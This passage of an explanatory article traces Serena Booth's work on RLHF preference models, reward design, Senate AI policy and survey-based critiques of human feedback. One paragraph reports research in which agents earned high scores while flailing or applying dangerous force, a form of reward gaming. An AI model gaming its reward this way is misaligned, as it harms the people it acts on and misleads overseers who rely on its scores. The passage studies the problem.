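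The trouble comes from errors in what the program learns. Preferences between clips of equal length do not show whether the best action should score 0, 0.1 or -0.1. If the best action scores 0.1 everywhere, an agent that can go in circles will do so forever, collecting a little reward each time. If it scores -0.1, the agent will try to end the task as soon as possible, even when it should carry on. Knox and colleagues used the best available loop to predict which failure would occur. Using the advantage as a reward changed performance in 75 of 1,080 training runs, and 73 of those matched the prediction. Adding clips that continue past the end of the task, with zero reward, brought the scores closer to 0 but did not remove the bias.

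Knox and colleagues apply the same reasoning to chatbots. Developers usually train a language model as if each reply were a separate task, which amounts to a discount factor of 0 and seems wrong for a long conversation. If the raters' preferences reflect regret, the learned scores already account for the rest of the conversation, so treating each reply separately is harmless. The evidence for this reinterpretation is indirect. All the preferences in these experiments came from a program that followed the regret model in small grid worlds, and nobody tested whether people rate chatbot replies that way. Knox and colleagues also warn against concluding that partial return is safe.

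Another option is to change how people answer. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) tested three ways to make people's choices fit a chosen preference model. The first gave people the information they needed to apply the model, such as values calculated from the true reward function. This was only a proof of concept, since anyone who already had that function would not need to learn it from preferences. The second trained people to follow a particular model. The third reworded the question they answered, which moved choices towards the intended model, but the effect was significant only for some models in some settings.

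Training raters is probably the more practical of these. But it matters less for most current language-model training, because the preference models hardly differ when each choice concerns a single step. They differ more when people judge longer sequences of actions.

### Later work on reward design

Booth returned to Hungry Thirsty after moving to Brown. *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues, 2025), which she co-authored, introduced a score for how well a reward function matches a person's preferences. The score uses a version of Kendall's tau to measure the agreement between the person's ranking of some trajectories and the reward function's ranking of the same trajectories by return.

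In their example, a reward function gives a car 10 for a safe trip, 0 for staying parked and -50 for a crash. A driver who crashes one time in ten averages 4, so the function ranks that driver above a parked car, but most people would rather stay parked. The two rankings agree on five of the six possible pairs and disagree on one, for a score of (5 − 1) / 6, or about 0.67.

Eleven RL practitioners then chose between pairs of reward functions, many from the 2023 study. They picked the better one 65% of the time unaided, 93% with the score, and 95% with the score and a plot of the two rankings. Without help, 55% of participants did no better than chance, which supports the 2023 finding that people struggle to see what a reward function will produce.

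The gain from the score is less surprising, because Muslimani and colleagues generated the "expert" ranking from the task metric. Participants could therefore see from the score which function agreed better with the right answer. The researchers have yet to test whether the score helps people write a reward function from scratch, or whether it works with a real expert's less consistent rankings.

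In *A Framework for Designing Reward Functions*, Shi and Knox (2026) cite the 2023 study as a reason to replace trial and error with a fixed procedure. The designer lists the basic objectives, finds measurable outcomes for them, and sets the weights by answering questions about pairs of trajectories. Because nobody has to invent numbers for individual states, the procedure should prevent mistakes like P25's. The paper presents theory and a method but doesn't test whether people design better rewards this way.

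Many researchers now leave the trial and error of reward design to language models, which write a reward function, train an agent on it and revise it. According to *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026), from researchers at the University of Edinburgh and Anthropic, the results typically far surpass rewards written by people. This qualifies the pessimism of 2023 about trial and error, which can work well when a machine does enough of it. The researchers did not repeat the 2023 experiments, but they found a similar problem in designing the automated systems, where only four of 30 design choices clearly helped across tasks and methods.

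They also found that the scores could be misleading. Simulated humanoids that flailed earned high scores for walking, and a simple script that hopped backwards did comparably well. In another simulation, a robot that scored well at scratching a patient's itch at one point pressed on the arm with more than 3,000 newtons, enough to cause severe pain. Only two people, both authors, rated how natural the behaviour looked, but the force measurement did not depend on their ratings. Unlike Hungry Thirsty, these tasks had no task metric that everyone could trust.

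## The US Senate and Brown University: AI regulation, teaching and new research (2023 to 2026)

Booth finished her doctorate as Congress began looking for people who understood AI. OpenAI had released ChatGPT in November 2022, and by the following summer senators were debating new laws with few technical staff to advise them. The American Association for the Advancement of Science (AAAS) recruited six AI specialists at short notice and placed them in Senate offices. Booth joined the Democratic staff of the Banking, Housing, and Urban Affairs Committee, which Sherrod Brown of Ohio then chaired, and worked on AI policy there until 2025.

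### The rapid response fellows

AAAS has funded science fellows in Washington for about 50 years, usually recruiting one class a year. Bordelon reported in *Key Congress Staffers in AI Debate Are Funded by Tech Giants* (2023), a Politico article, that the idea for an extra class came from Craig Mundie, a former Microsoft executive who still advised its chief executive and also advised OpenAI. At a dinner in July 2023, Mundie told the head of AAAS that the next regular class would not start until September 2024, which would leave Congress without specialists while it considered AI laws.

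AAAS recruited the fellows quickly. Kiri Wagstaff, a machine learning researcher in the same group, writes in *What I Learned Serving as an AI Fellow in the U.S. Congress* (2026) that she had a panel interview on 15 August, received a job offer on 18 August and flew to Washington on 30 August. All six fellows were at work by 5 September, according to Akin Gump's *Senator Offices Appoint Technical AI Advisors* (2023). The five besides Booth advised individual senators from both parties.

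Wagstaff analysed AI bills, met companies and constituents, and came up with ideas for new laws. One of her projects became a bill that a Democrat and a Republican introduced together in July 2024. The bill would create a national campaign to teach consumers what AI can and cannot do.

Microsoft, OpenAI, Google, IBM and Nvidia supplied about 35% of the money for the new fellowship. Foundations, nonprofits and individuals gave the rest. This included $150,000 from the Horizon Institute for Public Service, which already ran a separate AI fellowship in Congress with money from Open Philanthropy. None of the five companies gave money to AAAS's main fellowship programme that year.

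Tim Stretton of the Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group, told Bordelon that the arrangement was a conflict of interest. He said most people would worry if Bank of America or Chase paid for staff on the Banking Committee, where Booth worked. AAAS replied that the companies had no say in who became a fellow or which office each fellow joined. A spokesperson for Senator Brown said he would always stand up to industry. Mundie argued that good policy requires advice from people who build the technology.

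AAAS's reply covers hiring and placement, but a fellow might also be lenient toward a company that could later offer a job or a research grant. Bordelon's article gives no example of the money changing a bill. Booth's case is some evidence against capture, since she had left Google partly because its power worried her, and after the Senate she called for regulators to have more authority over technology companies.

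### Old laws and new systems

Booth set out those views in *Lessons Learned as an AI Policy Advisor in the United States Senate*, the summary of a talk for the 2025 AAAI conference. She calls it "a common misconception that AI is not regulated in any meaningful way". American laws rarely name a technology, so a law about lending applies whether a clerk or a neural network makes the decision.

Her main example is the Equal Credit Opportunity Act of 1974, an anti-discrimination law that Congress passed to improve women's access to financial services. Under the law, a lender that refuses a loan or offers worse terms must explain why. Booth says this "effectively precludes" lenders from using deep learning to help decide who is creditworthy, because nobody can properly explain how such a system reached its answer.

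That is a strong reading of the law, because the act, as she describes it, requires an explanation but does not prohibit any type of model. A lender could run a neural network, apply a feature attribution method to each refusal and send the applicant the highest-scoring factors. Whether this satisfies the law depends on whether the scores are right, which Booth's own research gives reason to doubt. In the tests she helped run at MIT, even the best saliency method attributed much of the network's output to irrelevant parts of the image. A lender using such a method could tell an applicant that their card balance was the problem when the network had responded to something else.

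The same tests also weaken her claim, because the rationale models, which classify a text from a few selected words, nearly always showed what they had used. Those models were neural networks too, and a lender could build a similar one for credit. The duty to explain also applies only to unfavourable decisions, so a lender could use a network to approve the easy cases and a simpler model for everyone else. The act makes it risky to refuse loans with opaque models, which is a narrower conclusion than Booth's.

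Booth also identifies gaps in the law. Banks rent computing and AI models from technology companies, and five of the seven federal financial regulators can examine and regulate those suppliers. The Federal Housing Finance Agency, which oversees mortgage finance, is one of the two that cannot. If a mortgage company's decisions depended on a faulty model from an outside supplier, the agency could question the company but not inspect the supplier. Booth's solution, which she calls "simple", is to give the agency the same authority as the other five. She also wants a new data protection agency, or a data protection bureau within the Federal Trade Commission.

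Another proposal is to update the law on disparate impact, which covers practices that harm one group more than others even if nobody intended it. This matters for AI because a model can cause such harm without anyone writing a discriminatory rule. Booth wants consumers to be able to understand and contest decisions that AI has influenced.

Booth herself raises a weakness of relying on old laws, which is that somebody has to decide what a law from 1974 means for a neural network. Under a doctrine called Chevron deference, courts used to accept a federal agency's reasonable interpretation of an ambiguous law. The Supreme Court ended this in 2024. Agencies can still apply old laws to AI, but a company that disagrees now has a better chance of winning in court. Clear new wording from Congress is therefore more valuable, even to someone who thinks the existing laws are good.

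Booth took the argument further in *Position: Strong Consumer Protection is an Inalienable Defense for AI Safety* (2025), a paper for the machine learning conference ICML. She argues that consumer protection laws, if agencies enforce and strengthen them, give businesses a reason to build safer AI. She opposes the view that AI safety needs an entirely new set of laws, although she considers efforts to write them valuable. Before the conference, Booth posted that the legal structures were stronger than she had expected when she went to Congress. She added that everything was currently broken, and that whether it stayed broken was "on us".

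In other posts that summer, though, she said existing competition law was not good enough for AI systems that make correlated decisions, such as pricing programs that end up charging the same high price without any agreement between their owners. She also wanted to go beyond protecting whistleblowers at AI companies and pay them, as the Securities and Exchange Commission does in finance.

Wagstaff, who did the same job in the same year, said in her 2026 talk that the United States had "almost no federal AI regulation (so far)". Her conclusion differs from Booth's partly because she was counting laws written for AI, while Booth counts any law that applies to it. The Congress of 2023 and 2024 passed several measures that mention AI, such as one for a trial of AI in refuelling aircraft in flight, but by Wagstaff's count none of them regulated it. The next Congress passed the TAKE IT DOWN Act,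 which prohibits publishing intimate images of people without their consent, including computer-generated ones, and requires platforms to remove them within 48 hours of a request.

The Trump administration initially pushed for less regulation. Its AI Action Plan of July 2025 called for rolling back rules on AI companies, according to *Are Existing Consumer Protections Enough for AI?* (Brennen, Frazier and Vinals Musquera, 2025), an early attempt to map existing protections. In December 2025 an executive order set out to challenge state AI laws that conflicted with the administration's policy.

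By the summer of 2026, Booth saw renewed interest in AI regulation in both parties. In the Watson School's *AI Policy Summer School seeks to build pipeline of AI experts*, she attributes this to a public backlash and says the administration had issued an order proposing voluntary government tests of new models before their release. Such tests would fill a gap in consumer law, which mostly acts after a product has reached the public, but they would do little for someone who wants to know why a bank refused them a loan.

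### Brown University and the summer school

Booth had accepted the job at Brown while still working in the Senate. She told Brown CS in 2024 that AI policy would be an integral part of her research there, and that she wanted to help students choose between industry, academia and government, which computer scientists often overlook. She defined advocacy as finding the people who can change things and "bringing them concrete proposals".

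The 2024 election changed Booth's plans for AI policy. In October 2025 she shared an essay she had written for the Simons Institute, where she had been a fellow that year. She said it was about her devastation at the election result and how she regained her optimism by working to educate scientists for government.

The main product of that work is a summer school at Brown's Center for Technological Responsibility, Reimagination and Redesign (CNTR). In CNTR's *Brown leads the charge in tech & AI policy education*, Booth says many programmes teach policymakers about AI, but few teach technical experts about policy. She also drew on her time running the MIT Science Policy Initiative.

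The first session ran from 22 to 31 July 2025. About 270 people applied, and 16 attended: eleven graduate students, three undergraduates and two postdoctoral researchers, according to Brown CS's *CNTR's AI Policy Summer School Teaches The Nation's Top Students*. The syllabus covered how the government works, export controls, consumer protection, audits of AI systems, risks from highly advanced AI, and how well regulation has worked in aviation, banking and healthcare. CNTR announced Wagstaff as one of the speakers.

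After a few days in Providence, the students took the train to Washington to meet congressional staff. They brought one-page documents, each explaining why a policy mattered to a particular member's voters. The White House had published its AI Action Plan less than a day after the school began, so the students looked for parts of it that both parties might support, such as cutting red tape for sustainable data centres.

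In July 2026 the school took 20 graduate students, who spent 14 to 19 July at Brown and the following week in Washington, where most had about four meetings. The Watson School quotes Booth as saying that the students are also constituents, and that their representatives usually agree to see them. This helps explain why first-year admissions gave priority to applicants from less represented states, preferring New Mexico to Massachusetts, for example.

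It is too early to know how many of these students will work in government. In an anonymous survey, one 2025 participant called the school among the best experiences of graduate school, but that is little evidence about later careers. Congress does seem to want more people like them, since Wagstaff counted 36 AAAS congressional fellows for about 90 openings. A summer school can increase the supply of advisers, but Congress would have to pay for them, and it already has trouble keeping fellows. The founder of TechCongress, another fellowship programme, told Bordelon that two-thirds of its fellows would like to stay in Congress but just under a third are able to, which he blamed on tight staff budgets.

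Booth's research group at Brown is the GIRAFFE Lab. She first represented it in public at a robot learning conference in Seoul in September 2025, where she spoke about using robots to test AI and AI to test robots. She taught Human-AI Interaction in autumn 2026 and is due to teach Foundations of AI in spring 2027.

In 2018, Booth won a graduate fellowship from the US National Science Foundation and a Presidential Fellowship from MIT. The human-robot interaction conference HRI named her one of its Pioneers, an honour for students. CIFAR made her an Azrieli Global Scholar for 2025 to 2027. She was selected as a Rising Star in EECS in 2022, according to CIFAR and her biography for the programme, although the programme also lists her under 2025. Her paper with Muslimani and colleagues on scoring reward functions won an outstanding paper award at the Reinforcement Learning Conference in 2025.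 In 2026, Brown's computer science department announced that she had received a CAREER award from the National Science Foundation. Besides CIFAR, her funders include the Survival and Flourishing Fund, a philanthropic organisation, and the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI.

### Human feedback as a survey

In her earlier work on human feedback, Booth studied what people's choices reveal about the reward function in their minds. At Brown she began asking who those people are and what companies tell them to prefer. In CNTR's *Are Preferences the Currency of Democracy?* (2025), an essay she wrote after a conference on language models, she says learning from people's preferences feels "intensely democratic" but is not.

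Booth says companies often screen raters for preferences the company finds agreeable. They then tell the raters what their preferences should mean, using words such as "helpful", "harmless" and "honest". Developers add more assumptions when they turn the raters' choices into a reward function. They have to assume something, because many reward functions fit the same choices, but a wrong assumption can lose what the raters meant. Booth finds the process "endlessly frustrating" and would rather write down an explicit objective. She went to the conference to meet survey researchers, who have long experience of measuring opinion.

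One result was *Helpful, Harmless, Honest?* (D'Alonzo, Kreuter and Booth, 2026), a paper for FAccT, a conference on fairness and accountability in computing. The paper describes RLHF as a mixture of survey research and content moderation, because developers collect, filter and combine people's judgements, and the result determines what a chatbot will and will not produce.

D'Alonzo and colleagues focus on how companies select and instruct raters, and find that current practice falls short of survey standards in four areas. One is construct validity, or whether a question measures what it is supposed to measure. If a company defines "harmless" for its raters, their answers reflect how they apply that definition, and may reflect little of what they would consider harmful themselves. Another is the definition of the population. A pollster has to specify whose opinions a sample represents, such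 as all adults in a country. Raters chosen for agreeing with a company represent, at best, people who agree with it.

The other two areas are how developers combine the answers and how they interpret the result. Suppose six of ten raters prefer answer A to answer B. Under the logistic preference model, a 60% share corresponds to a reward difference of ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.4. But if the developer records only the majority's choice, the data show only that A won, and training pushes the difference much higher. A difference of 4 would correspond to 98% of people choosing A. Keeping all ten votes avoids this error, but a reward difference of 0.4 still cannot show whether everyone leaned slightly towards A or four people strongly objected to it. Describing either result simply as what humans prefer would be misleading.

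D'Alonzo and colleagues conclude that RLHF, seen as content moderation, applies rules that are hard to scrutinise. When a social network deletes a post, the author can usually see that it has gone and look up the rule. But a chatbot's rules are spread through the numbers inside the model, and a user who receives a bland answer may not know that any rule applied.

They also read OpenAI's public technical reports, system cards (documents describing a model's testing and risks) and product documentation from 2017 onwards to trace changes in the company's reasons for its designs and in the terms on which people interact with its systems. They concluded that current disclosures about RLHF do not let outsiders judge properly how a system treats people with different values, and called for much stronger transparency standards. Their criticism centres on how raters are selected and instructed, so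 the most useful disclosures would presumably be how a company chose its raters and the full text of their instructions. The documents come from one company and show what it chose to publish, so they are better evidence about disclosure than about what happened inside OpenAI.

There is a good case for instructing raters, and part of it comes from critics of RLHF. In *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) point out that "helpful" may mean informative to one rater, emotionally supportive to another and practical to a third. If those raters disagree, they may be answering different questions. A shared definition would reduce that problem, but it would give whoever writes it more influence over the result. This is a better reason to publish the instructions than to abolish them.

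Ghafouri and colleagues also ask whether raters have preferences to report at all. They cite a classic 1964 study in which people answered the same political questions months apart, and on several issues the two sets of answers were only weakly related. They sort raters' answers into four types.

| Type of answer | Where it comes from | What developers should do |
|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | The rater has no opinion but has to answer | Exclude it or give it less weight |
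| Constructed preference | The rater forms a view on the spot, and it changes with the context | Improve the question and interpret the answer cautiously |
| Measurement artefact | The question or the rating process is faulty | Fix the process or screen the raters |
| Genuine preference | The rater holds a real view | Use it for training |

To tell these apart, developers can repeat a question later, reword it or change the order of the options. A genuine preference should stay the same under all three changes. A rater who consistently misreads "helpful" would also give stable answers, so developers need to check whether different groups understand the question the same way.

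Ghafouri and colleagues found in two existing datasets that removing the most inconsistent raters reversed the majority's judgment of harmfulness for 18.6% of prompts. Average ratings moved by 13.2 points on a 100-point scale. Dropping any group of raters would reverse some close votes by chance, but the inconsistent raters also tended to err in a particular direction, so their mistakes would not cancel out in a larger sample. The problem is probably smaller when one answer is clearly better than the other, which Ghafouri and colleagues accept is true of many RLHF comparisons.

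The reversals do not show which verdict was right. If people from some backgrounds find the questions more confusing, removing inconsistent raters could remove their views along with the inconsistent answers. A developer who cleans the data this way would need to report who was left out and how the results changed, as survey researchers already expect of one another.
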